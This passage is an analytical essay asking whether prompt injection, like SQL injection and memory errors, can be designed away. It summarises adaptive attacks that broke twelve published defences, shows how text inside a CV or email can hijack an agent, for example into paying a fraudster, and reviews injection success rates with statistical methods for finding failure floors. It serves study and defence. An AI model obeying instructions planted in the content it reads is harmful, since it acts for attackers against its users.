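The fix also took a long time to spread. David C writes that SQL injection was first described in the 1990s and that attacks peaked around 2010, when few websites that relied on SQL had dealt with the risk. After a decade of breaches, developers had better default tools, and he reports that the flaw is now rare in websites. These defaults protect programmers who follow the standard method, without requiring them to think about attackers. But they don't change existing pages, so an old page that still pastes text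 into commands remains vulnerable.

### Memory errors

Programs written in C or C++ can read and write memory with few automatic checks. Suppose a programmer reserves space for 16 characters and the program copies 40 into it. The last 24 overwrite whatever is stored next to that space, and an attacker who chooses those characters may be able to take control of the program. Another common error is to keep using memory after releasing it.

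Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) divides the industry's response to memory errors into four generations. Companies began by patching flaws as they were found. They then added mitigations, which make flaws harder to exploit, but these slow programs down and attackers keep finding ways around them. The third generation was automated searching, particularly by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Fuzzing found many errors, but others turned up in code that had already been fuzzed extensively. According to Google, memory errors typically make up about 70% of all vulnerabilities across the industry, a level it calls a stubbornly high plateau. Someone who looked only at these three generations could reasonably have concluded that memory errors were permanent.

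The fourth generation consists of languages that prevent the errors. In Rust, the compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, and rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Other checks happen while the program runs. For example, the program stops if it tries to read the twentieth item in a list of ten.

Rust is consistent with the theorems about undecidable questions because its compiler does not try to be exact. *Memory Safety Absolutists* (Sarnacki, 2026) notes that the compiler sometimes rejects safe programs. In the vocabulary of guards, it is sound but not permissive. These rejections are tolerable because the programmer can usually rewrite the code in a form that the compiler accepts. Honest senders cannot be expected to rewrite every message that a spam filter wrongly blocks.

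Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019. That year, memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen to 24% by 2024 and fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities also fell, so the drop in share was not just the result of other kinds of flaw becoming more common. The Hacker News (2025) gives 223 for 2019, and Google projected 36 for 2024 from the 27 it had counted by September.

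Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The number of flaws fell anyway because developers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. If a flaw survives for λ years on average, then after t years the density of flaws in unchanged code falls by a factor of

e^(t/λ).

Google's simulation uses an average flaw lifetime (λ) of 2.5 years, so half the flaws disappear in about 21 months. At that rate, five-year-old code has about 7.4 (e²) times fewer flaws per line than new code. The factor is 3.4 with lifetimes from a wider study of open-source software. Google therefore left most of the old code alone and concentrated on new code.

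Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which the team had found, before release, one potential memory-safety vulnerability. That is 0.2 per million lines, against roughly 1,000 per million for C and C++. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but even the top of the usual 95% range for a count of one, about 5.6, would mean 1.1 per million lines, or about 1/900 of the C and C++ rate. The Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. The exact ratio is therefore unreliable, but only a very large correction would remove the difference.

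The one flaw was in unsafe Rust. Programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe when they need to do something the compiler cannot check, such as communicate with hardware, and about 4% of Android's Rust is in such blocks. Android's standard memory allocator places forbidden areas around some pieces of memory, so on a phone with this allocator, the program would have crashed before an attacker could exploit the flaw. A mitigation from the second generation was therefore still useful after the redesign.

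Code written entirely in safe Rust can also fail, because it relies on a standard library that contains unsafe code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI-powered scanner to find several errors in that library. Some of them allowed a program with no unsafe code of its own to trigger undefined behaviour, in which case Rust's guarantees no longer hold. The redesign has therefore confined the failure to a much smaller body of code, which developers still have to get right.

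Sarnacki describes an argument among programmers over whether that is good enough. Some critics call Rust memory-unsafe because it allows unsafe blocks, and prefer Fil-C, a compiler for existing C and C++ programs. A program compiled with Fil-C stops when it tries to access memory it should not. An attacker might still be able to crash it, but a crash usually does less damage than a takeover. If it proves practical, Fil-C could protect old code that nobody will rewrite.

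Rewriting is also becoming easier. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how the company used AI to help translate giflib, an old image library, from C to Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version is as fast as the original, but that such translations still need human oversight. Vander Stoep still expects C and C++ to remain in use, and memory errors will persist with them.

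### Why two threats yielded to redesign

| Threat | Does the forbidden event have a formal definition? | Can a program enforce a boundary without guessing intent? | Does an opponent adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | No, since recipients want different things | Only for parts of the problem, such as forged domains | Yes |
| Malware | Only for particular actions, such as altering another program | Yes for those actions, no for harm in general | Yes |
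| SQL injection | Yes: a visitor's text changes the structure of a command | Yes, with parameterised queries | Yes |
| Memory errors | Yes: a program uses memory that it has no right to use at that moment | Yes, apart from unsafe code | Yes |

Opponents adapt in all four cases, so adaptation alone does not make a threat permanent. Attackers worked around memory mitigations for years, much as spammers worked around filters. The attackers' ingenuity mattered less once a programming language prevented the memory errors themselves, because there was no longer a detector to fool.

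A formal definition is not enough either. Cohen defined a virus precisely, yet proved that a program cannot always recognise one from its code. Designers made progress on SQL injection and memory errors by blocking the forbidden event at the point where it would occur, or by rejecting any program they could not verify. Both methods work only if the system can do its job without the forbidden event. A customer database never needs to run a visitor's text as a command, but an email service has to accept messages from strangers, and a general-purpose computer has to run new programs.

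The two groups in the table are not fully separate. Sender authentication removes one precisely defined part of the unwanted mail problem, forged domains, and app permissions do something similar for malware. Removing a flaw also leaves other ways to cause the same harm, since a thief with a stolen password can still read a database through valid queries. Four cases are also a small sample, and it is easier to see in hindsight which boundary would work. Before Rust, a programmer could have argued that an operating system needs direct control of memory and that no safe language could provide it at an acceptable speed.

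### The costs of the two wrong verdicts

If Android's developers had accepted memory errors as permanent in 2019 and the annual count of the resulting vulnerabilities had stayed at 223, Android would have had almost 190 more of them in 2024 alone. The new languages may not explain the whole difference, because Google thinks parallel work on the old code probably helped too. The developers would also have kept relying on mitigations, which can slow software down. Chrome's QR code generator, for example, ran 20 times faster after Google rewrote it in Rust and removed its sandbox, a restricted environment that had limited the damage from possible flaws.

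Some of the benefits would have been hard to predict. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that the team rolls back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. A manager who considered only the cost of security flaws would have undervalued the redesign.

Waiting for a cure can be just as harmful. A mail provider that believed Gates in 2004 and stopped improving its filters would have faced more spam in 2006 with weaker defences. A cure for SQL injection was already available while attacks were increasing, but websites suffered years of breaches because they had not adopted it.

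The two risks call for different decisions, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a failure costs a company $50 million a year without controls and $10 million a year with them, including the cost of the controls. Waiting two years for a cure without controls costs an extra $80 million, even if the cure arrives on time. Now suppose the company has the controls and is considering a $5 million redesign that, if it works, would save the remaining $10 million a year for ten years. Ignoring interest, the redesign is worth attempting if its chance of success is more than 5%. The company therefore shouldn't wait for even a likely cure before paying for controls, and it should keep looking for a cure even if it thinks one is unlikely.

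## Is prompt injection permanent?

SQL injection had a fix long before most websites adopted it, but in December 2025 two organisations warned that prompt injection may never have one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, published David C's blog post on 8 December, and OpenAI published its account of the resignation-letter attack on 22 December. David C notes that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, already ranked prompt injection first among the attacks that developers of language-model applications should consider.

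### Two statements, two claims

David C makes the design claim, describing a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater access on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check who is asking. He argues that language models will stay confusable because nothing in them inherently separates instructions from data.

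He hedges this conclusion, calling it "very possible" that nobody will ever cure prompt injection as completely as SQL injection, and later saying there is "a good chance" of this. In both places he means a cure that removes the cause, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection, so he could be right even if successful attacks became extremely rare. He also describes how current models work, and a different kind of model might not have the same problem. He is firmer in his advice to security teams, telling them that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" and that no product can fully remove it. But he gives no figure for that risk, so he isn't claiming that attacks will succeed at any particular rate.

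OpenAI makes the attacker claim, comparing prompt injection with online scams, which keep changing and never quite disappear. It hedges by saying only that a full solution is "unlikely" and by putting "solved" in quotation marks. In the same post, it calls prompt injection an open challenge that it expects to work on "for years to come", which suggests a long project more than an impossible one. It wants users to trust the agent as they would a competent colleague who knows about security. Such a colleague still occasionally falls for a scam, so OpenAI could meet this goal without a failure rate of zero.

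If someone built a model that reliably kept instructions and data apart, David C's argument would not apply to it, but OpenAI's comparison with scams still might. People know the difference between an order from their employer and a letter from a stranger, but scammers still deceive them by lying. Similarly, an agent that never obeyed a stranger's email would still have to use the information in it, and could pay an invoice into the wrong bank account because the email gave a false account number. A redesign could therefore end prompt injection in the strict sense but leave the agent open to fraud.

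### One sequence of tokens

David C illustrates the mixing of instructions and data with a recruiter's program that uses a language model to score job applications. The program joins the recruiter's instructions and a candidate's CV into a single sequence of tokens. Developers can put markers around the CV and train the model to treat the text between them as material to assess. But the markers are tokens too, and the model calculates its next token from the whole sequence. Whether the model follows an instruction in the CV depends on its training.

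A parameterised query fixes the structure of the command in advance. David C gives a second example, a feature of some ARM processors that tags memory with its purpose and enforces the separation. In both cases the separation holds for every input, including untested ones.

Without a built-in boundary between instructions and data, developers can't give the kind of guarantee that a database offers, but this doesn't mean a language model must fail at any particular rate. Language models have no built-in distinction between English and French either, yet they learn one in training and rarely get it wrong. How reliable a learned boundary between instructions and data could become is still an open question. In the notation for floors, if S contains all current language models, the floor could be zero even if every model in S can be hijacked somehow.

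Teaching a model to separate instructions from data is harder than teaching it to tell French from English in one respect. Attackers will search for inputs that make the model confuse instructions with data, while hardly anyone spends weeks looking for a sentence that makes it mistake French for English. Whether a learned boundary can hold is therefore an empirical question, to be answered by testing defences against capable attackers.

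### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences for language models, ten against prompt injections and two against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to get around the model's rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and some of its members had earlier broken defences for image classifiers.

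They used four kinds of attacker:

- a program that follows the model's gradients, as attackers of image classifiers do
- a language model that learns by reinforcement, meaning that it receives a score for each attempt and adjusts itself to score higher
- a search program that keeps the most successful texts and asks a language model for variations on them
- people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition.

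For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether an attack could break the defence, not how much computation it would need.

Three of the defences change only the prompt, for example by marking some of the text or by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Two were meant for prompt injection. Standard collections of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the search program succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, a defence against jailbreaks, failed against 98% of attacks by the reinforcement learner.

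Defenses based on training did no better. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard test for agents, but the search program raised this to 96%. StruQ, an earlier attempt to train a model to separate instructions from data, failed in every case the researchers tried, as did a model trained to resist jailbreaks.

Four of the defences were detectors, which classify text as safe or unsafe. The search program got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts didn't look like attacks, so a detector could have caught them only by also blocking much more harmless text. The last two defences relied on a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about. One failed every time, and the other, MELON, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who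 knew nothing about it and 95% against one who had read its description and code.

On the cases that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69% and the people, as a group, succeeded in all of them. For image classifiers, by contrast, a simple calculation finds attacks better than any person can, so a defender can use it to get a fair estimate of the worst case. Defenders of language models have no equally reliable tool, so a low attack success rate may only mean that the search was poor.

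The twelve failed defences, several of them similar detectors, don't show that a good defence is impossible, just as the thirteen image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 didn't. Nasr and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and they hope stricter testing will lead to reliable defences. They also didn't test designs that limit what an agent can do once an attacker has hijacked it. Their results do support the attacker claim for the language models and defences of 2025, at least where the attacker can practise.

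### The record since then

Developers have since published their own measurements, but some disclose far more than others. In 2026, VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of product and showed how attack success rates rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for one kind of product, tested with known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models. Most of the figures below therefore come from Anthropic, which chose the tests and sells the models.

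The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6 from the model's system card, the safety document released with it. The rest come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. "Computer use" means the agent operates a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Gray Swan is a security company whose test mixes several kinds of product. Percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded, unless the table says "at least once", which means at least one of the allowed attempts succeeded. Brackets give the number of test scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, and a dash marks a missing figure.

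| Model | Product surface or test | Attempts allowed | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Browser | 100 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 1 | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 200 | 78.6% at least once | 57.1% at least once |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) |
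| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% at least once | – |
| Mythos 5 | Browser | 10 | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% at least once | – |
| Sonnet 5 | Browser | 10 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.9% at least once | – |
| Opus 5 | Coding | 200 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
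| Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% at least once | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.8% at least once (safeguards unknown) | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% at least once (safeguards unknown) | – |

The safest comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, because Anthropic reports both on the same tests. Without safeguards, the share of injection attempts that succeeded fell by a factor of 8 to 13 on the three product surfaces in about eight weeks. Both models predict the next token, so that design alone does not keep the success rate near Opus 4.8's level. Progress seems to have continued. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, though it warned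 that Opus 5.5 was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's models improved less on the Gray Swan test. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, did about as well as GPT-5.5. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with a single attempt, more often than they did against Opus 5 with fifteen. Anthropic tested the OpenAI models through their public services, which may add safeguards.

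Prompt injection is much more likely to succeed when an attacker can try many times. In the coding test, fewer than 1 in 170 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded at least once in a third of the scenarios. An earlier Gray Swan test found a similar pattern for Opus 4.5. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers had at least one success 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had had the same independent 4.7% chance, the figure for a hundred attempts would have been 99%, so some scenarios were much harder to attack than others.

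Failures can also be concentrated in a few attacks. A 0.2% success rate per attempt, the figure for Opus 5 on the current Gray Swan test, could mean that every attack works once in 500 tries, or that one attack in 500 works almost every time. The second is much more dangerous. Anthropic points out that an attacker can place a single text on a public web page, where it may compromise any agent that reads it.

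A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection test. In the browser test published in July, attackers hijacked the same model in 71 of 129 scenarios when it had no safeguards. Of the four models in the browser test, Sonnet 5 had the lowest attack success rate there and the highest on Gray Swan's test. Letting Opus 4.8 reason at length before acting reduced the attack success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

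### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

The zero for Opus 5 led The Decoder to run the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Boris Cherny of Anthropic was more cautious. He called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet" and very hard to attack successfully, but did not say the problem was solved (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The reported numbers are correct. With safeguards on, no attack worked in ten attempts at each of the 129 scenarios. Without them, 3.7% of attempts worked, in 11 scenarios. The Decoder also states the main condition, that the zero success rate holds only with auto mode. In auto mode, one guard inspects incoming content for hidden instructions before the model acts on it, and another blocks potentially dangerous actions.

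Auto mode seems more responsible for the zero than Opus 5. Attackers hijacked Mythos 5 in more than half the scenarios when it was unprotected, but it also scored zero with auto mode on, and Opus 4.8 failed in only one scenario. The result is therefore encouraging for the product but is little evidence of whether the model inside it can tell instructions from data. It doesn't contradict David C, who advises developers to limit what a system can do instead of relying on the model.

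Claude Cowork, the product in the test, always runs the guard that inspects incoming content, so a user who leaves auto mode off is somewhere between no safeguards and auto mode. The table of browser results has no column for this setting, and neither of the two figures for Opus 5 describes it. The table also omits the share of legitimate actions that auto mode blocks. Readers need this share to know how useful the protected agent remains, because a guard that stopped every action would also score zero.

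Anthropic says that an attack has to defeat auto mode's two guards independently. If each missed one attack in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get past both. But the misses may be related, since an attacker who knows about both guards can look for an attack that both will miss. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tried, including combinations of several. Auto mode may be better than those combinations, particularly because one of its guards judges actions and not just text, but showing that requires an attacker who practises against the complete system.

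Anthropic warns, citing Nasr and colleagues, that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security. The Gray Swan test uses such a collection. Its 1,130 attacks came from a competition against earlier models, and the organisers kept those that worked on many of them. So the 2.0% for Opus 5 measures how well it resists attacks devised for other models. In the coding test, the attacker program practised on previous models before Anthropic used it against the new ones. Anthropic describes its browser test as adaptive and says the attacks came from professional testers, but does not say whether they revised the attacks against Opus 5 with auto mode running.

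In earlier system cards, Anthropic also reported results from a live bug bounty that rewarded outsiders for attacking the latest model directly. Such a bounty would be the most informative test of the zero result, but Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it released the model.

The table includes an earlier attack success rate of zero that did not hold for a later model. In February, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment without any safeguards. By July, attackers were succeeding against Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios, and in 38 of 40 when it did not reason before acting. Anthropic's later models may have been weaker in this respect, its attackers may have improved, or the tests may have differed in difficulty. Either of the first two would put users in danger.

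Anthropic's tests are harsher than ordinary use in some ways. The attackers in these tests could tune their attacks to the scenarios and try many times, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know exactly how the target is set up and risks detection with every failed attempt. This is a good reason to expect few successful attacks on an average day, but it is less reassuring about a determined attacker who buys the same product and practises on it privately.

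A fair reading of the zero is that one company has made browser attacks much harder, and that nobody had yet published a successful test of the strongest kind. The next section discusses how high the true rate could be after 1,290 failed attempts. The result applies only to browsers. With one guard running, attackers still succeeded against Opus 5 in 4 of 40 coding scenarios and 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios.

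### Could training supply the missing boundary?

David C anticipates the objection that developers could train a model to separate instructions from data. He lists such training among the methods that try to "overlay" the distinction on a technology that he says lacks it. Whether the training could refute him depends on how strong he means that claim to be.

He might mean that a learned boundary will always be unreliable. The results for StruQ and MetaSecAlign supported this in 2025, but their developers had trained them on attacks prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image classifiers. Training classifiers on fixed attacks failed, but training them on attacks continually optimised against the current model gave real, if partial, protection. OpenAI now trains its browser agent against its own automated attacker. The fall in successful attacks between Opus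 4.8 and Opus 5, measured without outside safeguards, is further evidence that what a model learns can make it much more resistant. If success rates keep falling against attackers who adapt to each new model, this version of the argument will be wrong.

He might instead mean that a learned boundary can never come with a guarantee. Even a score of zero can't refute that, because the next attack may be one nobody has tried. Refuting it would take a proof, such as the one randomised smoothing provides for images, which guarantees that no change smaller than a certain size will alter the label. Prompt injection has no obvious equivalent of size, because the attacker writes a new text, of any length and in any words, rather than making a small change to an existing one.

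A new kind of model might receive instructions and data through separate inputs. The design claim allows for such a model, and its success would confirm David C's diagnosis and end the failure he describes. But the data would still have to influence the output, or the model could not summarise a document. The designer would need to specify which influences are legitimate, and for some tasks nobody can do so in advance. OpenAI advises users against telling an agent to review their emails and "take whatever action is needed". A user who says this wants the agent to act on a colleague's emailed request to move a meeting, but not on a fraudster's request for a payment. Both requests are instructions inside data, so to tell them apart the agent has to judge whom to trust and what the user would want, as a spam filter does.

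For that kind of task, prompt injection resembles spam more than SQL injection, and the attacker claim will probably remain true however the architecture changes. The recruiter's program, by contrast, needs only a score for each CV, so a developer can leave the model unable to send messages or change files. A dishonest candidate might still get a better score than they deserve, but could not make the program do anything else.

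## How can a permanent floor be told from a falling rate?

When an agent resists every attack in a test, as Opus 5 with auto mode did in 129 browser scenarios, its true failure rate could be zero, small and falling, or small and no longer falling. The test cannot show which, but it puts an upper bound on the rate.

### What zero failures show

Suppose each trial fails with probability p and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

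n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

For 129 trials the limit is 3/129, or about 2.3%. Each trial is a scenario in which the attacker had ten attempts, so this is a limit on the share of such scenarios that an attacker would break within ten attempts. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the limit on the success rate per attempt would be 0.23%. But the ten attempts on each scenario share a task and a setting. If they always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 129 independent trials, and the limit per attempt would be 2.3% again. Anthropic also recorded no successes with extended reasoning switched off, but that test used the same 129 scenarios, so it doesn't double the number of independent trials.

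The true rate could be well below the upper limit, or even zero. But a clean test doesn't rule out a small floor. If the true rate were 1%, 129 independent trials would still all pass 27% of the time. Ruling out a 1% rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 clean trials, and ruling out 0.1% would take about 3,000. So a test can refute the claim that every useful system of a certain kind fails at least 1% of the time, because one such system with a low enough rate is a counterexample. Testing a single system can't establish the claim, since another system might do better.

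The rule of three has several conditions:

- The trials are independent.
- They are a random sample of the situations that the limit is supposed to cover. They can differ in difficulty, in which case p is the average failure rate.
- The tester notices every failure. If a checking program misses half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n.
- The tester reports every test, including those with failures.

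*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) illustrates how much the second condition matters. Saban tried 140 attacks built from handwritten templates on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in a browser, and none worked. The paper gives an upper limit of 2.60% on their success rate. (This is higher than 3/140, or 2.1%, because the paper's stricter limit allows a 2.5% chance of a clean test instead of 5%.) That limit applies only to those browser attacks. In a coding test, handwritten attacks of another kind succeeded against the same models up to 100% of the time.

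### Many copies of one attack

The independence condition fails when attacks resemble each other, and attack-finding programs tend to repeat themselves. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared two such programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 tasks given to the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist each collection and tested both copies on 40 other tasks, using three kinds of attack that were new to both copies. Against the most successful of the three, the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy failed on 11.

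The PISmith collection produced the weaker defence in three of four such comparisons, which used two models and two training methods. Only the gap between 19 and 11 is large. The other gaps are one or two tasks, and for the second model the two collections were almost the same size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected model. The comparisons therefore show that more attacks need not give a better defence, but not that they usually give a worse one.

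He and colleagues also looked for the cause. They had a language model break each successful attack into techniques, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. A language model then graded, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first two rounds. A new program rewarded for finding new techniques eventually reached about 0.60. The older programs had checks to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that their program could satisfy such checks by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

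The study was about training data, but the same problem affects tests. Suppose the attacks in 129 scenarios used only 20 techniques, and each technique worked either everywhere or nowhere. The test would contain only 20 independent trials, so if no attack succeeded, the upper limit on the share of techniques that work would be about 14%. Anthropic says it removed duplicates before choosing the attacks for the Gray Swan test, which helps if its method recognised the same technique in different words. A test with no successful attacks would be much easier to interpret if the developer published the number of distinct techniques tried.

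### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, an attacker with k attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

On the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. If the attempts were independent, each would have had a 0.13% chance of success, since 1 − 0.98^(1/15) ≈ 0.0013. Anthropic reports a higher single-attempt rate of 0.2%, which would give about 3.0% over 15 independent attempts.

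Other results are much further from independence. The rates below come from Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and Opus 4.6. The Claude models ran without safeguards.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts allowed | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
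| Opus 4.5, browser | 6.4% | 10 | 48% | 18.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.99% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

If each independent attempt had a 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would exceed 99% within 25 attempts. Against Opus 4.6, attackers reached a success rate of only 78.6% after 200 attempts, even though they could refine their attacks between attempts. So here too, some scenarios must be much harder to break than others. By the rule of three, a scenario that is not broken in 200 independent attempts probably has a success rate below 1.5% per attempt, compared with an average of 17.8% on the first attempt across all scenarios.

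The last row is the most uneven. Its 0.54% rate means about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked. A single repair to whatever makes that scenario vulnerable might remove the entire measured rate. An average rate that stays the same from one model to the next could also come from one unrepaired weakness, so it makes sense to look at individual failures before calling the average a floor.

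Differences in difficulty also change how fast failures appear. Suppose the success rates of different cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After k attempts, the average share of cases that survive is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 10% remain after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A single case with a success rate of one half has only a 0.2% chance of surviving nine attempts. The share of surviving cases therefore falls as a power law (in proportion to a fixed power of k), while the chance that any particular case survives falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports this combination for both mathematical problems and attempts to get around a model's rules. The power law depends on having enough very hard cases, and the paper reports that it was absent for one version of Llama 3.

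### Fitting a floor

Developers who repair failures see a similar pattern. They find the common failures early, and the rare ones take much longer to turn up. The failure rate may then fall roughly as a power law of the effort n, which could be the number of attacks used in training or hours of testing. To check for a floor, one can fit the curve

r(n) = c + a × n^(−b)

to the measured rates. Here c is the rate that would remain after unlimited effort, a is the part that effort can remove, and b sets how fast it disappears. If c is zero, the rate keeps falling towards zero.

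Curves with different values of c can look almost the same over the measured range. The table compares 10% × n^(−0.4), which has no floor, with 1% + 9% × n^(−0.48), which has a floor of 1%.

| Effort n | Rate with c = 0 | Rate with c = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| 16 | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
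| 10,000 | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Up to n = 16, the curves never differ by more than about 0.13 percentage points. A test with 2,000 cases can't distinguish them, because its margin of error is about one point when the failure rate is 5%. Even a tester who knew both curves exactly would need about 400,000 cases at n = 16 to have a four in five chance of identifying the right one. That number falls to about 8,000 at n = 100 and about 1,300 at n = 1,000. A developer who suspects a floor should therefore extend the range of effort rather than measure the early points more precisely.

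Another check is to compare successive doublings of effort. Without a floor, each doubling leaves 76% of the previous rate. With the 1% floor, the doubling from 8 to 16 leaves 78%, but the doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 leaves 93%. Repairs that remove a steadily smaller share of the remaining failures are therefore evidence of a floor, provided that the added effort is not redundant. If n counts attacks and most of the new ones are copies, the curve will flatten because the developer has stopped learning anything new. Trying a different source of attacks would show whether that is the reason. It also helps to check whether the same cases fail each time, as they would if something specific about them resists repair.

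An old experiment on ordinary software shows how far such extrapolations can diverge. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), reproduce the failure rate of a program after each of six repairs:

| Repairs | Failures per input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 10.7% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 4 | 0.21% |
| 5 | 0.12% |
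| 6 | 0.077% |

In the fitted trend, each repair cuts the failure rate by about 76%, and the program would need 23 repairs to be reliable enough for an aircraft. But most of the drop came from the second and third repairs. The last three cut the rate by about a third each, and at that pace the program would need about 71 repairs in total. The six measurements, all from one program, are also compatible with a floor just under 0.077%, in which case no number of repairs would make it reliable enough.

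Published results on prompt injection include even fewer comparable points. The curve has three unknowns, so it takes at least four measurements to contradict it. The same coding test measured rates of 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0.56% for Opus 5, and these two points are consistent with any floor from zero up to just below 0.56%.

Researchers who study how language models improve with size use the same kind of formula. They measure loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. As developers add data and computing power, loss falls along a curve that includes a constant called the irreducible loss. An independent reason to expect a positive constant is that a writer could often have continued a sentence in several ways. If a text recorded tosses of a fair coin, no model could achieve a loss below ln 2, or about 0.69 per toss. Like the Bayes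 error, the irreducible loss depends on the information available to the model, so a model given earlier pages of a document may predict the next page better.

For prompt injection, nobody has given a comparable reason why c must be positive. A good fit with c above zero would not provide one, especially if it relies on a long extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues used such a fit to predict a ceiling of about 90% for robust image classifiers.

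### Floors made by the answer key

Errors in an answer key can make a falling rate seem to stop. Suppose a share e of the answers in the key are wrong, and the model's true error rate is r. If the model's mistakes never happen to match the mistakes in the key, the measured error rate is

e + (1 − e) × r.

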